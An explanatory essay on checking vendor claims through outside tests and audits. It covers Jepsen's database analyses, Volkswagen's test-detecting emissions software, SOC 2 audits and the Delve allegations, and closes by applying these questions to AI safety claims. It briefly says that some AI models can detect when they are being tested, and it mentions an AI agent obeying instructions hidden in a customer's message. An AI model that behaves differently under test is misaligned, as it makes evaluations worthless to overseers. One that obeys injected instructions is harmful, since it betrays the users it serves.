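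A legal minimum standard can help in such cases. It also makes reputation more effective, because g is the difference between the cost of good work and the cost of the worst work a vendor can get away with. Raising the legal minimum reduces what a vendor saves by cheating, and Shapiro shows that customers can then prevent cheating by paying a smaller margin. In the earlier example, with a one per cent chance of detection, a standard that cut the possible saving from 10 to 1 would reduce the necessary margin from 111 to 11. When customers cannot judge a quality themselves, the standard will have this effect only if someone else checks that vendors meet it.

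## Looking for tests by outsiders

A buyer who cannot test a product can sometimes read the results of someone who has. For databases, the best-known outside tester is Jepsen, a small company founded by the engineer Kyle Kingsbury. It has analysed more than two dozen databases and related systems since 2013. The boiler firm never deals with a database directly, but its booking software almost certainly keeps appointments and invoices in one. Jepsen has not published an analysis of S3, although it has tested another Amazon service.

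Databases often run on several machines so that the records survive if one fails. The machines have to agree on what the records contain, even when messages between them are lost. Vendors advertise how well their databases do this, but few customers could check their technical claims.

### How Jepsen tests a database

Jepsen's software sets up the database on a group of machines, usually five to ten, and starts several client programs that read and write records at the same time. It keeps a log, called the history, of when each operation began and ended and what the database returned. Meanwhile a program called the nemesis causes faults. It may crash or pause machines, set their clocks wrong, or create a network partition by cutting the connections between them. Afterwards another program, the checker, compares the history with what the vendor advertises.

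The vendor's promise is usually a consistency model. *A distributed systems reliability glossary*, which the testing company Antithesis wrote with Jepsen, defines this as a set of allowed histories. If the recorded history is not in the set, the database does not meet the promise. Jepsen can find this out without reading the vendor's code.

Most of these promises concern transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that the database should treat as a unit. For example, when a customer pays an invoice, the booking software marks the invoice as paid and reduces what the customer owes, and it should make both changes or neither. A transaction commits when its changes become final. Serializability, a strong consistency model, requires the results to be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order.

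Snapshot isolation is weaker than serializability. Jepsen's *Snapshot Isolation* explains that each transaction works from a consistent picture of the whole database and must abort if another transaction has changed the same records in the meantime. Suppose the boiler firm always needs one engineer on call. Two engineers open the rota at the same moment, each sees the other's name, and each removes their own. Because they changed different records, snapshot isolation lets both transactions commit, and nobody is on call. Serializability would prevent this, because whichever engineer went second would have seen the first one's change.

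To detect such problems, Jepsen's transactions often add unique numbers to lists. If a later read returns the list 4, 9, then 4 must have been added first. If one transaction read the list and didn't see another's number, the one that read the list must have come first. A checker called Elle combines these orderings and looks for cycles, in which a transaction would have to come before itself. Any cycle shows that the transactions did not behave as if they had run one at a time, and some kinds of cycle also show that the database violated snapshot isolation.

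### MongoDB's "full ACID" transactions

MongoDB, a popular database, advertised "full ACID transactions" on its home page. ACID means that transactions are atomic (all or nothing), consistent (they keep the database's rules), isolated from one another and durable. A white paper specified that the transactions provided snapshot isolation. Kingsbury (2020), in *MongoDB 4.2.6*, tested that version on nine machines.

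Kingsbury first examined MongoDB's write concern, the setting that determines how many machines must accept a change before MongoDB reports success. The default was one, so a change could disappear if that machine failed before copying it to another. Kingsbury set the safer option, a majority, for the whole database, but MongoDB still lost changes it had confirmed. In one 30-second test with network partitions, confirmed changes to eight documents vanished. This happened because, according to the documentation, transactions ignored database-wide settings and went back to the weak defaults. According to MongoDB's research, about 80 per cent of customers of its hosted service used the default write concern.

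In brief testing with the strongest settings on every transaction and no faults, the results were consistent with snapshot isolation. But in one test, 1,461 of the 13,914 transactions, or about 10 per cent, belonged to cycles that serializability forbids. Someone who took the word "full" literally could complain about these, but not someone who had read the white paper.

When Kingsbury added network failures, MongoDB broke snapshot isolation as well, even at its strongest settings. It sometimes added the same number to a list twice. Some transactions showed read skew, meaning they read part of another transaction's changes and missed the rest, as if the invoice were paid but the customer still owed the money. Others showed cyclic information flow, in which two transactions each read what the other had written. One transaction read a number it had not yet added. Kingsbury suspected that MongoDB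 was automatically retrying transactions that had already succeeded.

Eleven days after he published the report, MongoDB attributed the anomalies to a bug in its retry mechanism. MongoDB says it fixed the bug in version 4.2.8, added a test for it to its own test suite, and made "majority" the default write concern from version 5.0.

Kingsbury also objected to how MongoDB had used an earlier Jepsen report, which MongoDB had paid for. *MongoDB 3.6.4* (Patella, 2018) found that operations on single documents appeared to be linearizable at the strongest settings, meaning that each operation seems to take effect at one instant, so any read that starts after a write has finished will reflect it. With a weaker write concern, the database lost 543 of 6,095 confirmed writes, nearly 9 per cent. Patella also tested a new feature that was supposed to guarantee causal consistency, under which nobody should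 see a reply before the question it answers. It failed to do so at the default settings. MongoDB maintained that the feature was working as designed, but added warnings to its documentation.

Kingsbury reported that by 2020 MongoDB discussed only the passing results on its web page about Jepsen, left out the settings they required and put the link to the report in a footnote. MongoDB also claimed there to offer "among the strongest data consistency, correctness, and safety guarantees" of any database. He asked MongoDB to cite the findings in context. A later version of the page gives the settings. It also quotes Patella's remark that MongoDB was one of the first commercial databases to implement causal consistency, but omits the finding that the feature failed at the default settings. The quotation is accurate, but a customer who reads only the vendor's summary of an outside test still relies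 on the vendor to choose what to mention.

### Amazon's managed PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a free database that AWS runs for customers through its Relational Database Service (RDS). In a multi-zone cluster, one machine accepts changes, and copies in other availability zones answer read requests. Customers can choose how strictly PostgreSQL isolates transactions. The strictest setting available throughout the cluster is "Repeatable Read". In PostgreSQL this setting normally provides snapshot isolation, so customers who chose it would expect snapshot isolation from RDS.

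In *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, Kingsbury (2025) ran about 150 write and 1,600 read transactions a second on an RDS for PostgreSQL cluster. He introduced no faults, but snapshot isolation still failed every few minutes. It failed in every version he tried, from the oldest AWS supported to the newest.

The failure he describes is a Long Fork. Two transactions, A and B, change different records. Transaction C sees A's change but misses B's, while D sees B's change but misses A's. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction sees the changes committed before its snapshot and no others, which gives the order

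A commits < C's snapshot < B commits < D's snapshot < A commits.

A would have to commit before itself, so no set of snapshots is consistent with what C and D read. Kingsbury concluded that the service might instead provide parallel snapshot isolation, a slightly weaker model that allows Long Forks.

In *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*, AWS confirmed the finding. It said its own tests had recently found the same behaviour, which PostgreSQL's developers had discussed openly since at least 2013. Kingsbury had not seen it in ordinary PostgreSQL, but he was comparing the cluster with a single machine, and AWS says the fault can appear in any PostgreSQL cluster with replicas, whoever runs it. AWS said the fault loses no data and rarely matters in practice. It suggested workarounds and promised to keep working with the developers on a permanent fix.

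For the boiler firm, the likely effect is that two office screens might briefly show two bookings in different orders. That is a minor fault, and Kingsbury called his work a "cursory exploration". But AWS's confirmation is good evidence that the fault exists, because AWS is unlikely to confirm a fault its service did not have. AWS does not say in its response whether it had told RDS customers about the problem before Jepsen published.

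### Who pays for the tests

Nobody paid Jepsen for either of Kingsbury's reports, though MongoDB had been a client. When a vendor does pay, Jepsen promises to name the funder in the report. The client can comment on drafts and suggest causes or workarounds, but it cannot alter the results. It can delay publication by up to three months, which gives it time to fix faults. Jepsen also publishes the code needed to repeat the tests. Until 2024, Jepsen's policy gave it only a veto over publication if it could not agree with a client about the content. Its *Ethics Policy Update* (2024) replaced the veto with final editorial control, which Jepsen's contracts had included since 2016.

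Jepsen's *Analysis* says that clients pay a flat weekly fee, so the price does not depend on the findings. Jepsen admits that being paid by clients still creates pressure to please them, since few companies enjoy reading about their product's faults. It says there is also pressure to find faults, because a tester that never found any would have little to sell, and clients often worry that an entirely favourable report would look like tampering.

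### The cars that recognised the test

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a new car model to pass a laboratory emissions test before it can be sold in the United States. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds for about half an hour. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The council expected clean results and hoped to present them to European regulators as an example.

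The limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.07 grams a mile. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens met the limit when California's air regulator ran the official test on them in its own laboratory.

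The university published its results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. Regulators kept testing, found that emissions were still too high and refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained why. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to recognise the test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official procedure, the car turned on its full emission controls. At other times it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the limit. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later put the number worldwide at about 11 million.

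The laboratory measured a car's emissions during one particular half-hour, and regulators assumed the car would behave similarly for the rest of its life. That assumption is risky when the manufacturer knows the test schedule in advance, because it can design a car that passes the test but isn't clean. The crudest way to do this is to install software that detects the test, but a manufacturer could also tune its engines only for the speeds and temperatures in the schedule. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

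The likelihood ratio shows how much the software weakened the laboratory test as evidence. If a clean car passes the test 99 per cent of the time and a dirty car 5 per cent, a pass is about 20 times as likely from a clean car. If software lets dirty cars pass 99 per cent of the time too, the ratio falls to 1, and a pass is no evidence that a car is clean. Repeating the test in a more reputable laboratory would not help, as California's results showed.

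### What makes a test informative

The university's test worked because the vendor had not chosen or prepared for the conditions. Jepsen gets a similar advantage by generating its operations at random. A vendor may know that Jepsen will cut network connections, but the only way to prepare for every possible sequence of operations and faults is to build a database that handles them in general. Jepsen can therefore publish its method without making the test much easier to cheat. A vendor can also run Jepsen's software itself. ArcadeDB did so 34 times and published the results, with a clear warning that Jepsen had neither run nor reviewed the tests. These results deserve more weight than a slogan, but ArcadeDB chose which operations and faults to include.

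A public method lets others catch the tester's mistakes. Jepsen's *All Posts* describes how Jepsen traced apparent faults in the database etcd to a separate program that its tests had used to communicate with etcd. Jepsen's *Distributed Systems Safety Research* reports that Jepsen fixed a major bug in one of Elle's checks in October 2026, though not in the list-based kind that Kingsbury used on MongoDB and RDS. Publishing the code also gives Jepsen a stronger reason to be honest, because a vendor that disputes a result can repeat the test and expose a false finding.

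A favourable test result is weak evidence if the vendor would have hidden an unfavourable one. Suppose a sound product passes a test 95 per cent of the time and a weak one 50 per cent. If the result of a single test will appear either way, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 in favour of the product being sound. If the vendor commissions five independent tests and publishes only a pass, a weak product will pass at least one 97 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.03.

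Jepsen's published record suggests that it reports good news as well as bad. In 2020 it found no problems with etcd's basic reads and writes but serious ones with its locks, and in 2024 it judged a database called Datomic to be safer in some respects than its vendor claimed. But Jepsen will not disclose a contract's existence without the client's consent, because readers might assume the worst about a delayed report. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Jepsen has published every analysis that a vendor paid for.

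The product tested must also be the one customers use. Volkswagen's cars ran their emission controls differently in the laboratory and on the road, so in a sense the product tested was not the one customers drove. With software, the difference is usually the version. MongoDB says that it fixed the retry bug in 4.2.8, but the latest MongoDB version in Jepsen's list of analyses up to December 2025 is 4.2.6. Customers can trust MongoDB's claim or hire someone to check it, which is easier because Jepsen (2020) published test code that lets the user choose the version. S3 customers cannot choose a version, and AWS has rewritten the code that handles their requests, so an outside test of S3 could go out of date without anyone outside AWS noticing.

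### What outside tests miss

Jepsen's tests can prove that a fault exists but not that a system has none. They are also too short to support a claim like eleven nines of durability. Most of Jepsen's analyses take between four and twelve weeks. A test that wrote 150 records a second for twelve weeks would make only 1.1 billion writes. If it lost none, the rule of three would put the chance of losing a write below about three in a billion, provided that the writes were independent. No record in the test would be more than twelve weeks old, so the result would also be weak evidence of how many records survive a year.

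Causing faults on purpose makes rare problems appear sooner, but it doesn't show how rare they are. The average rate of loss depends on how often the network fails and how many writes the database loses when it does, and Jepsen measures only the second. Suppose MongoDB, with the weaker setting, lost 9 per cent of writes during a real network failure, as it did in Patella's test. A customer who wrote at a steady rate and whose network failed for one hour a year would then lose about one write in 100,000. If the network failed for a day a year, the customer would lose 24 times as many.

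Outsiders are also limited in how they can test a service that runs in someone else's buildings. Jepsen generally doesn't cause faults when it tests hosted services, and nobody outside Amazon could arrange to switch off two availability zones to see what happens to S3. The attacks in the Gulf did roughly that, when the customers' only copies of their data were at stake.

Testing a product cannot show how its vendor behaves out of customers' sight. If Zoom kept keys to its customers' meetings, as the FTC alleged, customers could not have learned this from a clear call. Jepsen also could not tell the boiler firm whether a storage company's staff read customers' files, whether the company removes the passwords of people who leave, or whether it plans to replace broken disks more slowly next year. Vendors do commission reports on some of these internal controls, for which the auditor has to examine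 the company as well as its software.

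## Reading an audit report and checking the auditor

The usual report on a cloud vendor's internal controls is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A control is a routine a company uses to prevent or catch mistakes, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes SOC reports as examinations in which certified public accountants (CPAs) evaluate a service company's controls over its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. Only a licensed CPA firm can issue a report, and the vendor chooses and pays that firm.

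### What the auditor examines

A SOC 2 report can cover five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly). Every report covers security, and the vendor decides which others to add. Someone buying storage would also want the report to cover availability, because that includes backups and recovery.

Most reports have the same parts, and it matters who wrote each one. The auditor's opinion comes first, followed by a signed statement from the vendor's managers that the report is accurate and their description of the system. The next part lists the vendor's controls, with the auditor's test of each one and the result. The vendor can add remarks at the end, which the auditor does not examine. The opinion, tests and results should be the auditor's own work, and the rest comes from the vendor.

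A report is either Type I or Type II. Suppose a storage company has a rule that it closes a departing employee's account within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks whether the company had a suitable procedure in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether the company followed it over a period, usually three months to a year. The auditor might sample the employees who left and look up when the company closed each account. Any account that stayed open for more than a day is an exception. A Type I report is much weaker evidence, since a company could write the procedure just before the date checked and ignore it afterwards.

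Sampling limits what even a Type II report can establish. A thief may need only one open account, but if the company forgot to close the accounts of 5 per cent of departing employees, a random sample of 25 would contain no exceptions about 28 per cent of the time (0.95²⁵). By the rule of three, a clean sample of 25 shows only that the failure rate is below about 12 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

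An unqualified opinion means the auditor found the description fair and the controls suitable and, in a Type II report, effective, in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the auditor found the same, with a stated reservation. An adverse opinion means the problems are too serious and widespread for a qualified opinion, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. A report with an unqualified opinion can still contain exceptions, if the auditor judged that they did not matter much or that another control made up for them. The owner of the boiler firm might judge those exceptions differently, and so should read the test results as well as the opinion.

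The vendor also lists controls that it assumes its customers run, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. A storage company typically assumes that customers protect their passwords and decide who can delete files. If the boiler firm never closed the account of a receptionist who left last year, the auditor's opinion doesn't cover the risk that she will use it.

None of this certifies eleven nines of durability. An auditor could confirm that Amazon's programs inspected stored data and that engineers answered the alarms, which would be some evidence that S3 repairs damage quickly. But the auditor does not estimate how often machines fail together or give an opinion on the yearly chance of losing an object. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), the AICPA's vice-president for assurance discussed why a SOC 2 report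 is not a certification of any kind. The auditor's opinion also covers a period that has already ended. A truthful report that every control in Bahrain worked throughout 2025 would not have made the data there any safer from the attacks of 2026.

### Whether the report covers the service

The auditor examines only what lies inside the system boundary, which the vendor sets in its description. A company with twenty products may have a report that covers only three of them. The owner should look in the report for the exact name of the service the firm uses, the legal entity that runs it and the locations where it stores the firm's data. AWS publishes a list of the services its SOC audits cover, including S3. A service that a vendor launched last month may not be covered until the next report.

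Suppliers make the boundary harder to follow. The boiler firm's booking software might run on AWS, and the booking company's report can either include AWS's controls or leave them out, which auditors call a carve-out. If AWS is carved out, the owner also needs AWS's report and should check that the booking company runs the controls AWS expects of its customers. Otherwise each company may assume the other is making the backups.

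Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by a law firm, also advises buyers to ask when the testing took place and what has changed since. If the test period ended in March and the vendor moved to new data centres in May, the report describes buildings that the vendor no longer uses. Vendors often cover the time since testing with a bridge letter, which is only their own statement that nothing important has changed.

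The report also has to cover the quality the buyer is worried about. A SOC 2 report on the developer of the boiler firm's AI agent would cover matters such as who at the developer can read customers' messages, but it would not be evidence that the agent ignores instructions hidden in those messages.

### What a clean report does to belief

Suppose that 10 per cent of vendors who claim to run a certain set of controls do not really run them. An auditor catches 60 per cent of these false claims and never wrongly fails a true one. Of 1,000 vendors, 100 make a false claim. The auditor catches 60 of them and misses 40, so 940 vendors get a clean report, of whom 40 do not deserve it. The chance that a vendor with a clean report is making a false claim is

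(0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.04/0.94 ≈ 4.3%.

The clean report has cut the chance that the claim is false by more than half. If the auditor catches only 5 per cent of false claims, 995 vendors get a clean report and 95 of them made false claims, so the chance is still about 9.5 per cent. A clean report from the first auditor is 2.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The second auditor's ratio is only 1.05. On a subject that the auditor does not test, such as the eleventh nine, the ratio is 1 and the buyer learns nothing from the report.

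A good auditor and a poor one might issue identical clean reports, so the buyer needs some idea of which kind wrote the report. Knowing that most auditors are good is not enough, because vendors choose their own auditors. Suppose a vendor's claim has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and four auditors in five catch 60 per cent of false claims while the fifth catches 5 per cent. If vendors chose at random, a clean report would lower the chance of a false claim to about 5.4 per cent. But vendors with something to hide have good reason to look for a poor auditor. If they all find one, a clean report from an unknown auditor lowers the chance only to about 9.5 per cent.

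Honest vendors have some reason to choose a strict auditor. KPMG (2026), itself an auditor, warns companies that their reports lose credibility if their auditor breaches the independence rules. That will worry a vendor only if its customers can tell auditors apart.

Audits can also change what vendors do. In the earlier example, a vendor with a future profit worth 90 and a one per cent chance of being caught would cheat whenever doing so saved it more than 0.9. If an auditor would catch it 60 per cent of the time, and all its customers would leave after a bad report, that threshold rises to 54.

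### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 anonymous critics accused Delve of arranging worthless audits for hundreds of businesses. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups, and had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) had already reported CPAs' warnings that the push for high-volume SOC work could reduce the reports' quality and objectivity.

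DeepDelver (2026) made the accusations in *Delve*, which Infinity Compliance (2026) dates to 19 March. The author writes as an employee of a former Delve customer and says several customers worked on the piece together. They had obtained a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. They counted 494 SOC 2 reports among 575 files, 259 of them Type II. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about company policies appeared in 492.

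DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, that the audit firms signed them without doing real work, and that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Some drafts supposedly contained the auditor's final opinion before the client had supplied a description of its system.

Delve denies this. Its chief executive told customers that the claims were false and did not affect the validity of their reports. Infinity Compliance quotes the company as saying "We have never signed an audit report" and reports its statement that independent auditors review the evidence and make the final decision. Delve also said that customers can choose their own auditors, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities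 to standard industry templates.

Templates could explain why reports describe controls in the same words, since companies that set up their controls with the same software will have similar controls. They explain identical results less well. DeepDelver found that in all 259 Type II reports, the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If each company had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping every customer during that period, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million. All the reports also recorded no security incidents and no significant changes of staff, and answered a control about insurance with a remark about incidents that was missing the same word.

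However, Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts, and a draft might contain sample results for an auditor to replace. So it matters a great deal whether the signed reports differed from the drafts, and what the auditors did in between. DeepDelver says the auditors signed the template unchanged. The author is anonymous and has a grievance, but also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet about false answers to a customer. People seldom invent such things about themselves, though admitting them anonymously is less risky.

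Some customers decided to leave Delve without waiting for a finding. Inc. reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. IANS, a security advisory company, told Delve's customers to reread their reports and get written confirmation that the auditors had designed and carried out their own tests. Y Combinator, one of Delve's investors, removed the company from its public portfolio, and Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the two had "parted ways". UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Insight Partners, which had led Delve's largest funding round, deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one.

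The official response has been more general. In May, the AICPA, a professional body and not a government regulator, issued new guidance to the people who review SOC 2 auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a firm's audits do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client. The article does not mention Delve.

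No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* links Delve to legal claims over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. But Captain Compliance promotes a competing platform on the same page, and lawyers looking into the breach have not shown that a bad audit caused it. The allegations are still enough reason for a buyer to treat a report that Delve helped prepare as if it came from the 5 per cent auditor, until the auditor shows otherwise. The chance that the claim is false then returns to about 10 per cent, so the report does not prove that the company's security is bad.

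### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

An experiment in India tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses the auditor. The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

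Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every plant they reported was over the limit, they had caught only 7 of every 59 offenders, or 12 per cent. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59 per cent to about 56 per cent (52/93).

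Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under the two systems, so it did not arise because more honest people got the new jobs. Pollution from plants in the new system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This was a modest fall relative to how much readings vary from plant to plant, but it happened without any change to the pollution limits or the penalties.

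The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The auditors also measured something that a second inspector could measure again, whereas no one can directly observe whether a software company held a board meeting last March. The regulator in Gujarat had the power to impose the new system, but no one assigns auditors to cloud companies. The closest a buyer can come is to ask how the vendor found its auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if its arrangement with a compliance-software company limits its ability to decide what to examine, obtain evidence or report problems. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one such company would risk losing business if it failed many of them. The same conflict arises when AI developers choose their own evaluators.

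### Who audits the auditor

One objection to relying on audits is that the auditor might be lying or mistaken, just as the vendor might, and so might whoever checks the auditor. On this view, an audit only lengthens a chain of people vouching for one another. Hardwig held that such a chain is sound only if somebody at the end of it has the evidence.

SOC 2 audits already have several layers of review. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), CPA firms that do these audits must have another accountant review their work every three years. The reviewer examines the firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits, which must include SOC 2 work. The result is a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. In some cases, another expert then checks the reviewer. New York also has a state committee that oversees peer review and meets about four times a year, according to the New York State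 Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026). Of all these people, only the original auditor is likely to have examined the vendor.

The AICPA points out that even a passed peer review gives no assurance about an individual audit. The results are confidential by default. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, looked up 261 firms that issue SOC 2 reports and found that 193 had a current pass on public record. Another 31 had completed a review but not disclosed the result, 17 had old or overdue reviews, nine had never had one, seven had passed with deficiencies, and four had failed. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which competes with Delve and recommends auditors to its own customers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the AICPA's database is open to anyone, and the boiler firm's owner could look up an auditor there within minutes.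 A new firm's first review is normally due only after 18 months, so some auditors have no record yet. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) suggests asking the auditor for its peer review and about any ties to a software provider.

Each layer of checking usually needs much less work than the one below, so the objection is usually not fatal. Suppose an auditor earns $5,000 by signing a false report and would lose $100,000 of future income if anyone found out. Signing false reports stops being profitable once the chance of discovery reaches 5 per cent, so it is enough for an inspector to recheck one report in 20, chosen at random. A third person can keep the inspector honest by rechecking one inspection in 20, which is one report in 400.

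Peer review falls well short of this for a busy firm. A reviewer who opens one file from an auditor that has signed 300 reports has a 0.3 per cent chance of choosing any particular false one. The new guidance tells reviewers who suspect a problem to select several files, often about five, but that raises the chance to only 1.7 per cent. Reviewers are also supposed to compare the files with one another, however, and if a firm has signed the same report 300 times with different names on it, comparing any two will reveal the copying. The guidance should therefore work much better against mass copying than against an auditor who deliberately ignores problems at one important client.

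An auditor also must not know in advance which of its audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US regulator of public-company auditors planned to inspect, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra and the California Board of Accountancy Hold KPMG LLP*. Like Volkswagen, KPMG knew what would be tested, and it revised some of its files before the inspectors arrived.

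Someone must also be willing to punish the failures that inspectors find. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Blake Oliver recalls that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits it inspected at the audit firm BF Borgers. He says the firm faced minimal consequences for years, until the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with fabricating documents behind more than 1,500 company filings. The PCAOB may now be less tolerant. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports the board's largest mass revocation so far, though the board does not supervise SOC 2 work.

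The inspectors in Gujarat also had the advantage of measuring the smoke again. A peer reviewer mostly reads the auditor's files, and if a client invented the minutes of a board meeting, the auditor's copy will look as convincing as the original. More readers of the same files would not help. Hardwig's condition requires somebody who has the evidence, and a single inspector who takes new measurements meets it better than several layers of committees.

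### Comfort and knowledge

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and argued that much of it produced comfort instead of knowledge. Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they check its system for checking itself. The organisation then arranges its work to leave records that auditors can check, whether or not this improves the work. Outsiders see only the final opinion and have no good way to tell a careful audit from an empty one. When a scandal breaks, people tend to blame the particular auditor and ask for more auditing.

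SOC 2 is an audit of controls, and a vendor could keep perfect records of its weekly security meetings even if nobody at them noticed anything. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, once a vendor hands the report over, the buyer relaxes and moves on. DeepDelver says that quite a few large companies never looked at the report and just ticked a box.

Power's charge is that a clean report is about as likely when the vendor's claim is false as when it is true. He would have been nearly right about Gujarat's old system, where a clean report barely changed the odds. He would have been wrong about the new one, because the auditors' reports became much more accurate and the air and water got cleaner, which is hard to explain if the audits were only a ritual. So the charge seems to apply to particular ways of choosing and checking auditors rather than to auditing in general, and Power himself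 did not think all audits were worthless.

His point about controls is harder to answer, because better-paid auditors would still examine routines rather than results. The usual defence is that routines are often the only thing an outsider can examine, as with S3's durability. A company that never closes old accounts is also more likely to have a break-in than one that does. Testing the routine therefore gives some evidence about the result, but how much depends on how closely the two are linked, which the auditor has not tested.

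A buyer can also learn more by asking to see something the report mentions. DeepDelver's company had told customers that it paid experts to try to break into its systems, when it had only run an automatic scan. Customers who accepted the SOC 2 report never discovered this. Others asked to see the results of the test, and according to DeepDelver, the company lost several sales because it had trouble answering such requests.

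## Applying the same questions to AI safety claims

A SOC 2 report does not cover whether the boiler firm's agent will obey an instruction hidden in a customer's message, so the owner has little evidence beyond the developer's own safety claims. A safety claim is an AI developer's statement about what its model will not do, how well its safeguards work, or what the company will do about risk.

### Three kinds of claim

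Some safety claims rest on test results, many of which developers publish in a system card, a technical report that accompanies a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a 303-page card for Claude Mythos Preview. As itbb notes in *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, Anthropic called Mythos its "best-aligned" model so far (roughly, the one that best does what its developers intend). In the same card, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both statements can be true, because if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does four times the damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

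A clearly different score from a rerun with the same settings would show that a reported test score is wrong. The claim that Mythos is "best-aligned" is harder to refute because it also covers untested behaviour. The best evidence against it would be that Mythos misbehaves more often than earlier models when given the same work.

Developers also claim that particular safeguards work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. He says that a set of protections called ASL-3 should continue to apply to Anthropic's models across the board. These protections include filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic later reported that the filters had been off for roughly 50,000 contractors, who had about 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The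 Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters flagged.

Anyone who says a safeguard works is therefore claiming both that it is on and that it stops what it should when it is on. A dangerous answer that got past an active filter would count against the claim that the filter stops what it should. The contractors' accounts refuted the claim that the filters were on, at least for readers who took "across the board" to include contractors, but they are not evidence of how well the filters work when on.

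Other safety claims are promises about the company's conduct, and they turn out false if the company breaks them while they are in force. Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Continuing without those safeguards would have broken the pledge, but Anthropic removed it from its new policy, so it can no longer be broken. Amazon's durability claim changed in a similar way when AWS stopped saying that S3 could survive the loss of two facilities and began saying that it could survive the loss of one availability zone.

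### How these claims compare with eleven nines

The table puts the same questions to S3's durability and to safety claims about an AI model.

| Question | S3 durability | AI safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Is the specification fixed? | Yes. The file that comes back must match the one the customer stored. | Only in part. Somebody has to judge which answers are harmful, and experts may disagree. |
| Can anyone count the trials? | Yes, in object-years, though one event can destroy many objects together. | Developers can count test questions, but not every situation a model might meet. |
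| Is failure visible? | Only to a customer who checks every file. | A wrong booking is. A leaked address may not be. |
| Is the product stable? | Amazon has rewritten the code, but old files must still come back intact. | A developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may behave differently. |
| Are there adversaries? | Yes. Thieves delete files and armies attack buildings. | Yes. People search for messages that defeat the safeguards. |
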